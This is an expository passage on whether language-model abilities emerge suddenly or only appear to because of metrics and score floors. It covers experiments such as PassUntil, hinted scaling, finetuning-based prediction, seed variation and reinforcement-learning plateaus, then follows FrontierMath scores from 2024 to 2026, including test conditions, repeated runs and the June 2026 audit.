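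A follow-up by some of the same researchers found that a smooth metric did not make performance predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' scores tracked training compute. They illustrated the results with ARC Challenge, a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI.

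When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, its correlation with computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Counting only the probability assigned to the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

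To predict a model's multiple-choice score, a researcher has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2%, but also doubles that of a wrong answer from 1.5% to 3%. The model has improved as measured by the probability of the correct answer, but that answer's share of the two is still 40%, so the model still chooses wrongly.

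### Jumps made to order

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to produce one wherever they like. Schaeffer and colleagues chose image tasks because they knew of no reports of sudden abilities in vision models. They ran three experiments:

- They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and rebuild photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR100. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, such as 0.003 or 0.004, and the networks seemed to learn to rebuild images suddenly.
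- They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters from a collection called Omniglot. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size. When a network had to classify three in a row correctly to earn any credit, the rise became abrupt.
- They trained LeNets, an older type of image network, to recognize handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose smoothly, but a sharp rise appeared when the networks had to get every digit in a set right, especially if the graph included only a few network sizes.

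These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can make smooth improvement look sudden, but not that it did so with the language models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Tasks that stay abrupt

Wei and colleagues had already found jumps under metrics that give partial credit. One was BLEU, which counts the runs of one to four words that a model's text shares with a reference text. Performance on a BIG-bench task that involves transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet also jumps under BLEU. Berti and colleagues cite this task and three others, including French-to-English translation, as evidence that some jumps don't depend on the choice of metric.

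A metric can give partial credit and still change sharply in response to a small change in error rate. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues note that BLEU takes a geometric mean of the scores for matching runs of one to four words, so a zero at any length makes the whole score zero. A three-word output that matches its reference perfectly scores zero because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. A jump in BLEU scores is therefore weak evidence that the models changed abruptly.

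Wei's better evidence is that the LaMDA models' loss on the phonetic alphabet task has a large kink at the model size where their scores start to rise sharply. Neither all-or-nothing scoring nor a small test set can explain that kink. Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. If the chance of getting each token right only rises with size, all-or-nothing scoring can make the curve steeper but can't make it fall. On multiple-choice tasks, though, a tempting wrong option could produce such a dip.

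Later work found more jumps that remain when the metric changes. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and a Chinese exam, C-Eval, and found that the jumps remained under both the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Models below a certain size learned almost nothing from the biographies, and the transition also appeared in the loss.

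In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden changes during the training of Pythia, a set of small public models with copies saved throughout training. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The task scored only the next token, so the model didn't have to get every token of a long answer right. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies. For most of training, these copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

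Slow growth in a probability can also be hard to see, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on an ordinary graph. But Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, from the copy of a model saved just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. That suggests a real change in how the model worked, although these models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks were very simple.

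### Smooth curves and forecasts

By 2023 both sides agreed that some quantities improve smoothly while exact scores stay flat, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. For Wei, that depended on whether a smooth metric on small models could predict a large model's exact score, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but Wei wrote that some other behaviors were unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation.

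Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on a computer science blog, accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematics but rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of correct steps, and people often can't identify those steps before someone has solved the task. They may know exactly how the loss will fall and still not know which new tasks the next model will be able to do. On this view, the jump in usefulness is real even if every component improves gradually.

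Some of the disagreement also comes from looking at only a few famous models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two public leaderboard snapshots, of 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic flat line followed by a sharp rise. Scores changed gradually with model size, sometimes in waves. The comparison is not entirely fair to Wei and colleagues, because a leaderboard mixes models with different training data and methods. If each model family jumped at a different size, the average would still look gradual.

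Reviews from 2026 treat the question as unsettled. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from February, warns that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably, but adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October, calls the suddenness "contested". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which ones reflect real changes inside the models.

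### From model size to release date

On a small new benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring, such as FrontierMath's hardest tier, a run of scores near zero is compatible with steady improvement, as it was for the smaller LaMDA models. The selection problem also applies, because with dozens of benchmarks and many models, some graphs will show a dramatic jump, and people are most likely to share those.

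The argument for smooth improvement is harder to apply to a graph of scores by release date. Schaeffer and colleagues started from the well-documented finding that loss falls smoothly as developers enlarge a model and otherwise train it in much the same way. A graph by release date compares models from different companies, with different training data and methods, and a developer may have introduced a new technique between one point and the next.

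Better prompting can produce a jump without a larger model or a new metric. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a sharp improvement in adding large numbers once people prompted models to work step by step. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have detected such an effect because they kept the outputs fixed.

Rescoring answers for partial credit is also difficult on very hard problems. Counting correct digits is a natural way to give partial credit for a sum, but not for a final answer in research mathematics. A model could be one digit off by luck, or have nearly all of the proof right and give a completely different number. Fair partial credit would require someone to grade the working.

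Loss on the correct answer is hard to use as a substitute. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the probability it then gives to the correct answer depends on what it has written. Outsiders also often can't see these probabilities. To repeat the 2023 experiment on a jump in FrontierMath scores, researchers would need the full solutions from both the models that scored near zero and their successors, and graders able to recognize a good start on a problem that takes experts days.

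## Experiments that measure performance below the floor

Giving partial credit can reveal progress on a test where models score zero, but it also changes what the test measures. Some researchers have looked for progress while keeping the original measure. They have let models attempt each problem thousands of times, shown them part of the solution, trained them briefly on the task, or trained many copies of the same model to see how much the result varies.

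### Sampling until a model succeeds

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can fail a problem 99 times and solve it on the next attempt. Hu, Liu and colleagues used this randomness to measure very small success rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). Their procedure, PassUntil, has a model try a problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 gets a rate of 0.005%, where an ordinary test would almost certainly record a zero.

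The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They tested them on the programming problems in HumanEval and on two BIG-bench tasks, one about dates and one about naming a film from a string of emoji. With so many attempts, lucky guesses become a problem, so they removed film titles that are also common words, such as "it". Some of the small models succeeded only about once in 100,000 attempts, but success rates rose steadily with size and roughly followed this formula:

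success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants fitted to each task. The formula combines the earlier rule for long answers with the finding that loss falls as a power of model size. Each time a model doubles in size, −ln(success rate) shrinks by the same factor. If that factor is 0.7 and the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the success rates of six models, each twice the size of the last, are:

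0.001, 0.03, 0.4, 1.9, 6, 14%

On a 50-question test with one attempt per question, the first three would probably all score zero.

Hu and colleagues fitted their curves to results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, they predicted 5.987% for one series, and the model scored 5.990%. That accuracy was probably partly luck, because the same method's predictions were about 3% too high on HumanEval for the other series and 19% too high on the emoji task. They also extrapolated only to a model 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for the fit.

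Not every task followed the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, improvement accelerated as models grew, with −ln(success rate) shrinking by a larger factor at each doubling of model size. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few data points to judge the trend.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a solution follows the formula, success on the whole solution can slow down relative to the formula but can't speed up, because the easy steps improve quickly at first and the hardest step later limits the model. The researchers suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the one that improves faster eventually takes over, but they did not look for these mechanisms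 inside the models. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better, but it had more constants to adjust, and each task had only 20 questions.

### Hints

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds too often, and it can be very expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt by a leading model at a cyberattack test from the UK's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. At a 1% success rate, each success would cost $300,000 to $500,000 on average.

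Van Adrichem and colleagues make the problems easier instead. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. They can adjust the amount of help continuously, down to the original benchmark with no help.

Researchers tested the effect of hints on Delphi, a family of models that differ mainly in how much computation went into training them. Without hints, the models scored near the floor on GSM8K until training reached 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, all models trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

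Scores with hints improved predictions of scores without them. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped function of model size and hint level to the small models, then used it to predict larger models' scores without hints. Across several model families on GSM8K, Humanity's Last Exam and AIME (a mathematics competition), the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted to ordinary scores. For one family, a curve fitted to the ordinary scores of the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% on AIME for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast from hinted scores was off by 3 points.

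Using the stronger model, researchers needed only Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with a thousand times as many. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. Because the steep rise was predictable from such small models, it is hard to describe it as an ability appearing from nowhere.

Models near the floor may have no single correct ranking. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and ranked them once by average success rate and once by pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 at five attempts and 0.05 at fifty, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

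Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, while another has a 50% chance on 2% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Both score 1% on average. With fifty attempts per problem, the first would solve about 39% of the problems at least once, and the second about 2%.

### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues linked the jumps that remain under smoother metrics to pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting its training text. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's loss with its scores on twelve benchmarks.

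Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

Du and colleagues scored models on the two exams, which have four options per question, by accuracy, by the average probability that the model assigned to the correct option, and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability assigned to each option and its true value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others).

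All three showed the threshold. The Brier score also improved before loss reached 2.2, but it did not fall below 0.75, which is what a model gets by assigning 25% to every option. A model that puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02. It could improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without getting any better at identifying the correct answers.

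This is strong evidence that the metric alone doesn't cause the jump. If models had been gradually getting better at the exams, the probability of the correct choice should have risen above 25% earlier, because unlike accuracy it has no cutoff.

Du and colleagues counted only exact answers on GSM8K, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the threshold there. The threshold loss of 2.2 is specific to their models, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens.

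### Predicting an ability by finetuning

If a skill is already partly present in a small model, a little finetuning (further training on examples of a particular task) may bring it out. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to predict when larger models would score above the floor.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored near chance on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), while the larger models eventually did better. After finetuning, weaker checkpoints could also score above chance, and with more finetuning examples, so could checkpoints from earlier in pretraining.

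The researchers finetuned the small copies on different numbers of examples, *D*, and modeled the pretraining loss at which scores leave the floor as:

threshold loss = k × (ln *D*)^α + C

They fitted k, α and C, then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the one they later found with the larger models. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict it using models trained with about a quarter of the computation that the first successful model needed, and on CommonsenseQA and CoLA with about half.

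The method predicts when scores will start to rise but was not designed to predict how high they will go. It was also somewhat unreliable on GSM8K, where one prediction failed even though another, based on weaker models, had succeeded. The researchers also applied the method to a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which LLaMA 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that scores would leave the floor at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to test.

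Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might bring out a skill the model already has, in which case the ordinary score understated the model's ability. Or it might help the model learn a new skill faster, in which case the score of zero was accurate. Like Du and colleagues, they still saw a sudden rise on MMLU when they used a probability instead of accuracy, and they also saw one on CommonsenseQA.

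A similar problem arises with coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. Many models that have had only pretraining can't issue a correctly formatted command, so they fail every task even if they could have fixed the bug. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) instead assesses pretrained models using records of successful work by fully trained agents. It reports that across ten pairs of public models, three versions of this test ranked the pretrained models in nearly the same order as their fully trained counterparts ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

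### Many copies of the same model

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. But the outcome also depends on a random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models generalizing well to the longer numbers and others doing badly. As model size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, while the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

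Suppose that every training run ends with a score of either 0% or 90%, and that the chance of scoring 90% rises from 10% to 30, 50, 70 and 90% over five model sizes. The average scores over many runs would be 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81%. A developer who trains one model of each size might easily get 0, 0, 0, 90 and 90%. The jump between those models is real, even though the chance of scoring 90% rose steadily with size.

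The change was partly sudden, however. No single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, and highly successful models first appeared at three layers. The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any token of the answer.

The researchers then tried larger models, replacing the last layers of Qwen2.5 models with random values and retraining them on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 500 million parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. The loss on the correct answers also split into two groups.

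Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means that a model wasn't giving valid answers. The scores therefore mainly separated models that had learned the multiple-choice format from those that had not. Learning the format might also explain Du and colleagues' threshold. A model that had learned some chemistry but couldn't match an answer to its letter would look like it was guessing under all three of their metrics. The change at the threshold may therefore be real without being a gain in knowledge of the exam subjects.

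Baherwani and colleagues also found that chance affects whether and when a model learns a task. They compared ten seeds for each size of Pythia model on continuing a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do it, but at different points in training, and some smaller ones never did. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found much less variation in when induction heads form. These are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. They formed at nearly the same point in training for all three seeds, and a formula based on batch size and context length predicted when. A test of three seeds could miss an occasional failure, but the result suggests that the timing of a sudden change inside a model can be predictable.

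### When the training has a floor too

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. If only complete solutions earn a reward, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. All-or-nothing scoring then affects what the model learns as well as how its progress looks.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with puzzles based on an old computer game. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it. When the researchers rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, it improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with fewer than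 0.01% of its programs fully correct.

They then took a model trained with partial credit and began rewarding only complete solutions. It succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. Someone who tested the model only before and after would have seen a jump from about 0 to nearly 100%, and would have concluded correctly that it had learned to do something new. But the plateau does not prove that nothing was improving.

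Easier problems can also get a model past the floor. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that several specialized training methods all failed on a graph-search task their model had never solved, but adding easier examples worked. A mathematical analysis, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), suggests that even with a mix of easy and hard problems, a model may spend a long time near zero at each new level of difficulty before improving rapidly.

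*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the odds of such a jump in advance. Small models played a game in which the usual tool for an obstacle sometimes stops working and the player must switch to another. In 210 training runs with models that rarely switched before reinforcement learning, the models learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle tested in 53 runs, for none in 138 and for some in 19.

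The training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model can learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. The researchers used the untrained model's success rate to calculate how many such groups to expect. The model had a 10% chance of learning to switch when they expected about 10 such groups, a 50% chance at 35 and a 90% chance at 80.

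The standard run had 102,400 attempts, split into groups of four. About 34 groups would be useful if switching wins once in 3,000 attempts, but only three or four if it wins once in 30,000. Models with either success rate would probably score zero on an ordinary test, yet the one with the higher rate would have roughly even odds of learning the skill, while the other would have very little chance. These numbers are specific to this game, but they suggest that success rates far below the floor can affect what a model learns next.

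### Conflicting results and larger models

These experiments all show that models with the same near-zero score can differ in ways that matter later. It is less clear whether their abilities grow smoothly, partly because the researchers used different methods on different kinds of test. Hu and colleagues' method excludes multiple-choice questions, while Du and colleagues applied their continuous metrics only to multiple-choice exams. The results on GSM8K are easier to compare. Du and colleagues found a threshold there, but the Delphi models, when given hints, showed steady differences well below the point where their ordinary scores rose. At least part of the flat stretch on GSM8K therefore looks like a floor effect.

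The evidence also conflicts on how far pretraining loss determines a model's abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that supports Du and colleagues, finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their training data are the same. But in Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment, training loss formed one smooth cluster while MMLU results formed two. Near a threshold, loss may determine the probability that a model has an ability without determining which models have it. However, Zhao and colleagues had damaged their models before retraining them, and ordinary pretraining may be less erratic.

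Chance would also affect charts of benchmark records, which show only the best model at each date. If each new model had a 10% chance of acquiring an ability, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten new models would acquire it. The record could jump while most models of the same size still scored zero.

Results from small models can also be misleading because they are sensitive to training settings. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and found no clear relationship between size and loss when they tried only four combinations of settings per size. With 256 combinations, the relationship was clear enough to predict the loss of larger models accurately. Results also vary randomly between training runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one run per size instead of averaging several, the mean error of their Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2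 points.

Predicting how the best released models will perform is harder still, because most of the successful forecasts here depended on keeping training data and methods nearly constant. Even the largest LLaMA 2 model that Snell and colleagues used had less than half as many parameters as the largest GPT-3.

The reinforcement learning results may be the most relevant to reasoning models, but they come from some of the smallest models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' largest model had 85 million parameters. They also tried OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the experiment.

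## FrontierMath from 2024 to 2026

The best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 87% in June 2026. Both the models and the test conditions changed over those nineteen months, whereas researchers can hold conditions constant in experiments with small models. Developers introduced reasoning models, Epoch AI let models write ten times as much per problem, and in June 2026 it corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Some of the most widely quoted scores came from OpenAI, which used its own test setup. Epoch AI has published enough detail to set rough limits on how much some of these changes contributed to the rise.

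### Problems, tiers and marking

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first set of problems, including professors and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a large integer or a matrix. Besiroglu and colleagues call the problems "guessproof", meaning a model has less than a 1% chance of getting the answer without doing the mathematics.

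Models can reason at length and run Python code before they submit a short program that returns their answer. Grading is automatic and all-or-nothing. The reasoning isn't graded, so a model can get full credit through a lucky assumption.

Naskręcki, who wrote one of the Tier 4 problems, analyzed eleven attempts at it. The solution takes seven conceptual steps. Only one of the attempts produced the right answer, but together they covered most of the solution. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a success rate of one in eleven would mean the model got each step right about 71% of the time. At 90% per step, it would solve the problem 48% of the time.

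Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. Most of the people who wrote these problems were professors or postdoctoral researchers, and each condensed a few weeks of research into one problem, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位 (QbitAI).

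Combining easier and harder tiers should make a score rise more gradually, since models can earn points on the easier problems while still failing the hard ones. Models do solve a larger share of the problems in the lower tiers. The mix may help explain why scores rose above the floor so soon after launch, but it can't explain the steep rise that followed.

### The scores

The table lists the main scores in order. After Epoch AI published a few problems as samples, its own tests used only the private ones. The last two rows show scores on the corrected problems.

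| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | | Epoch AI |
| Dec. 2024 | o3, before release | 25% | | OpenAI |
| Apr. 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Best when Tier 4 launched | | about 5% | Epoch AI |
| Oct. 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | | Epoch AI |
| Oct. 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Nov. 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
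| Jan. 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Mar. 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Epoch AI |
| Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% | OpenAI |

The June scores come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the September score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. After the corrections, 41 private Tier 4 problems remained, so a score of 98% means 40 were solved. 量子位 reports a Tier 4 score of 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 instead of 88%, a difference of one problem.

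Tier 4 was not much harder for models than Tiers 1–3. It had seemed to be a separate and much harder level because scores on it started near the floor when models could already solve a fair share of the lower tiers. But in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, matching Gemini 3 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 about four months earlier, and by June Claude Fable 5 did equally well on both.

### The two scores for o3

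In December 2024, about six weeks after Epoch AI had reported that no model scored above 2%, OpenAI announced a score of 25% for o3, one of the first reasoning models. A bounded score can exaggerate progress in the middle of its range, but it understates progress near the floor. In log-odds, 2% is −3.9 and 25% is −1.1, a gain of 2.8. The same gain would take a model from 50% to 94%. At the rate in the earlier example of steady progress, two units a year, it would take almost a year and a half. Since 2% was only an upper limit on the earlier scores, the gain may have been larger; starting from 1%, it would be 3.5.

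The jump to 25% is therefore large even in log-odds, but the test setup accounts for part of it. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. A rise from 2% to 10% is a gain of 1.7 in log-odds, the same as a rise from 50% to 84%. The gap between the two companies' results was even larger for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported 32% when the model used Python, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

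Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) or more computation per problem. It may also have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole difference for o3. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set of 290 problems included those 45, a model that solved only those would score about 16%. It would still score about 12% if Epoch AI had moved ten of the 45 to its public samples. The rest of the difference must come from the model, the scaffold, the computation or chance.

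The 10% score is more comparable to the launch score because Epoch AI ran both tests, although it rewrote its testing code in between. The 25% score shows what OpenAI could get from o3 under its own conditions, and may be a better guide to what later models would do routinely. GPT-5 reached 25% in Epoch AI's standard test in 2025.

### More tokens, tools and agents

Epoch AI raised its limit from 100,000 tokens per problem to 1 million in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. It had already tried the larger limit on GPT-5, which scored 29% instead of 25%. That is a gain of only 0.2 in log-odds, and two runs of the same model can easily differ by four percentage points. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on 3% of the problems. The change probably mattered more for later models if they wrote longer solutions, but it can't account for much of the rise up to October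 2025.

Tools and scaffolds can make a larger difference. Before the June corrections, Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents in a research workflow, scored 48% on Tier 4. AgentWiki compares this with 19% for the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. In log-odds, the difference is about 1.4, half the size of the jump from 2% to 25%. Whether it counts as a gain in ability depends on whether one is assessing the model alone or the whole system.

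Technical failures can also lower a score. Gemini 3 Pro's runs on three of the 48 Tier 4 problems failed repeatedly because of connection errors with Google's servers, and Epoch AI marked those problems wrong. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25% instead of 19%. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after similar trouble, so the change of procedure could explain part of the rise from 19% to 31% between the two models.

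### Repeated runs

A score from one attempt per problem treats a problem that a model solves one time in ten much like a problem it never solves. To tell them apart, a researcher at Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 a total of 32 times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the resulting pass@N scores:

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Number of problems |
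|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 |

Earlier work on other benchmarks had suggested that each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of points. On FrontierMath, the first doubling added 5.4 points and the last only 1.5, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. As a check, GPT-5 made another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. These failures also suggest that the models were not gaining many points by guessing, although these problems may also be the hardest to guess.

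On one attempt, GPT-5 solved 85 problems, or 63% of the 134 that it solved at least once. A later model could therefore raise the score from 29% to 46% by solving those 134 problems every time. That would be a real improvement in reliability, but it might not involve any mathematical idea that GPT-5 lacked.

The researcher then added every other run Epoch AI had, including runs of ChatGPT Agent, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Different models mostly solved the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it was the only one of these models that could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that further attempts would bring the total to less than 70% of the benchmark, even on the generous assumption that different models would all succeed on different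 problems.

If a new model sets a record by solving only problems among the 165 already solved, models have become more reliable. If it solves many problems outside that set, models can do something that no earlier model had done in any of these runs. The boundary is inexact because a model may be capable of solving a problem and still fail in dozens of attempts. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would need 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it once. The list of problems solved at least once therefore has a floor effect, as a score does, though at a lower level.

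Models had collectively solved nine of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 by October 2025, and 13 by the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, plus four that no model had solved before. Its total of 15 beat the previous record of nine by six problems. Four of those six came from the new solutions, and two came from greater reliability on problems that models had already solved.

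GPT-5.4 Pro's record two months later was mostly a gain in reliability. It solved 18 problems, only one of which had not been solved before. On that problem, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently used a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its highest ordinary setting together solved 18 problems, as many as one run of the more expensive Pro version.

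When a test gives each model one attempt per problem, a steep rise in scores can come from either new abilities or greater reliability. For example, if a model's success rate on a group of similar problems goes from 5% to 60%, its score on those problems jumps even though it could already solve some of them occasionally.

### The June 2026 audit

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of the problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% in its estimates, but both figures were far too low.

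Some errors had already lowered models' scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. On one, the grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated. After Epoch AI corrected it and reran the stronger models, two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. On a 48-problem test, two problems account for about four percentage points of the score.

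According to 量子位, OpenAI then found more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch AI began an independent audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and asking mathematicians to check them. In May it announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12. It had corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, it changed or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

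All the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed much the same. Before the correction, the highest scores included GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 and Google's co-mathematician's 48% on Tier 4. After the correction, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A chart combining these scores would show a jump of about 40 points, partly because the test changed.

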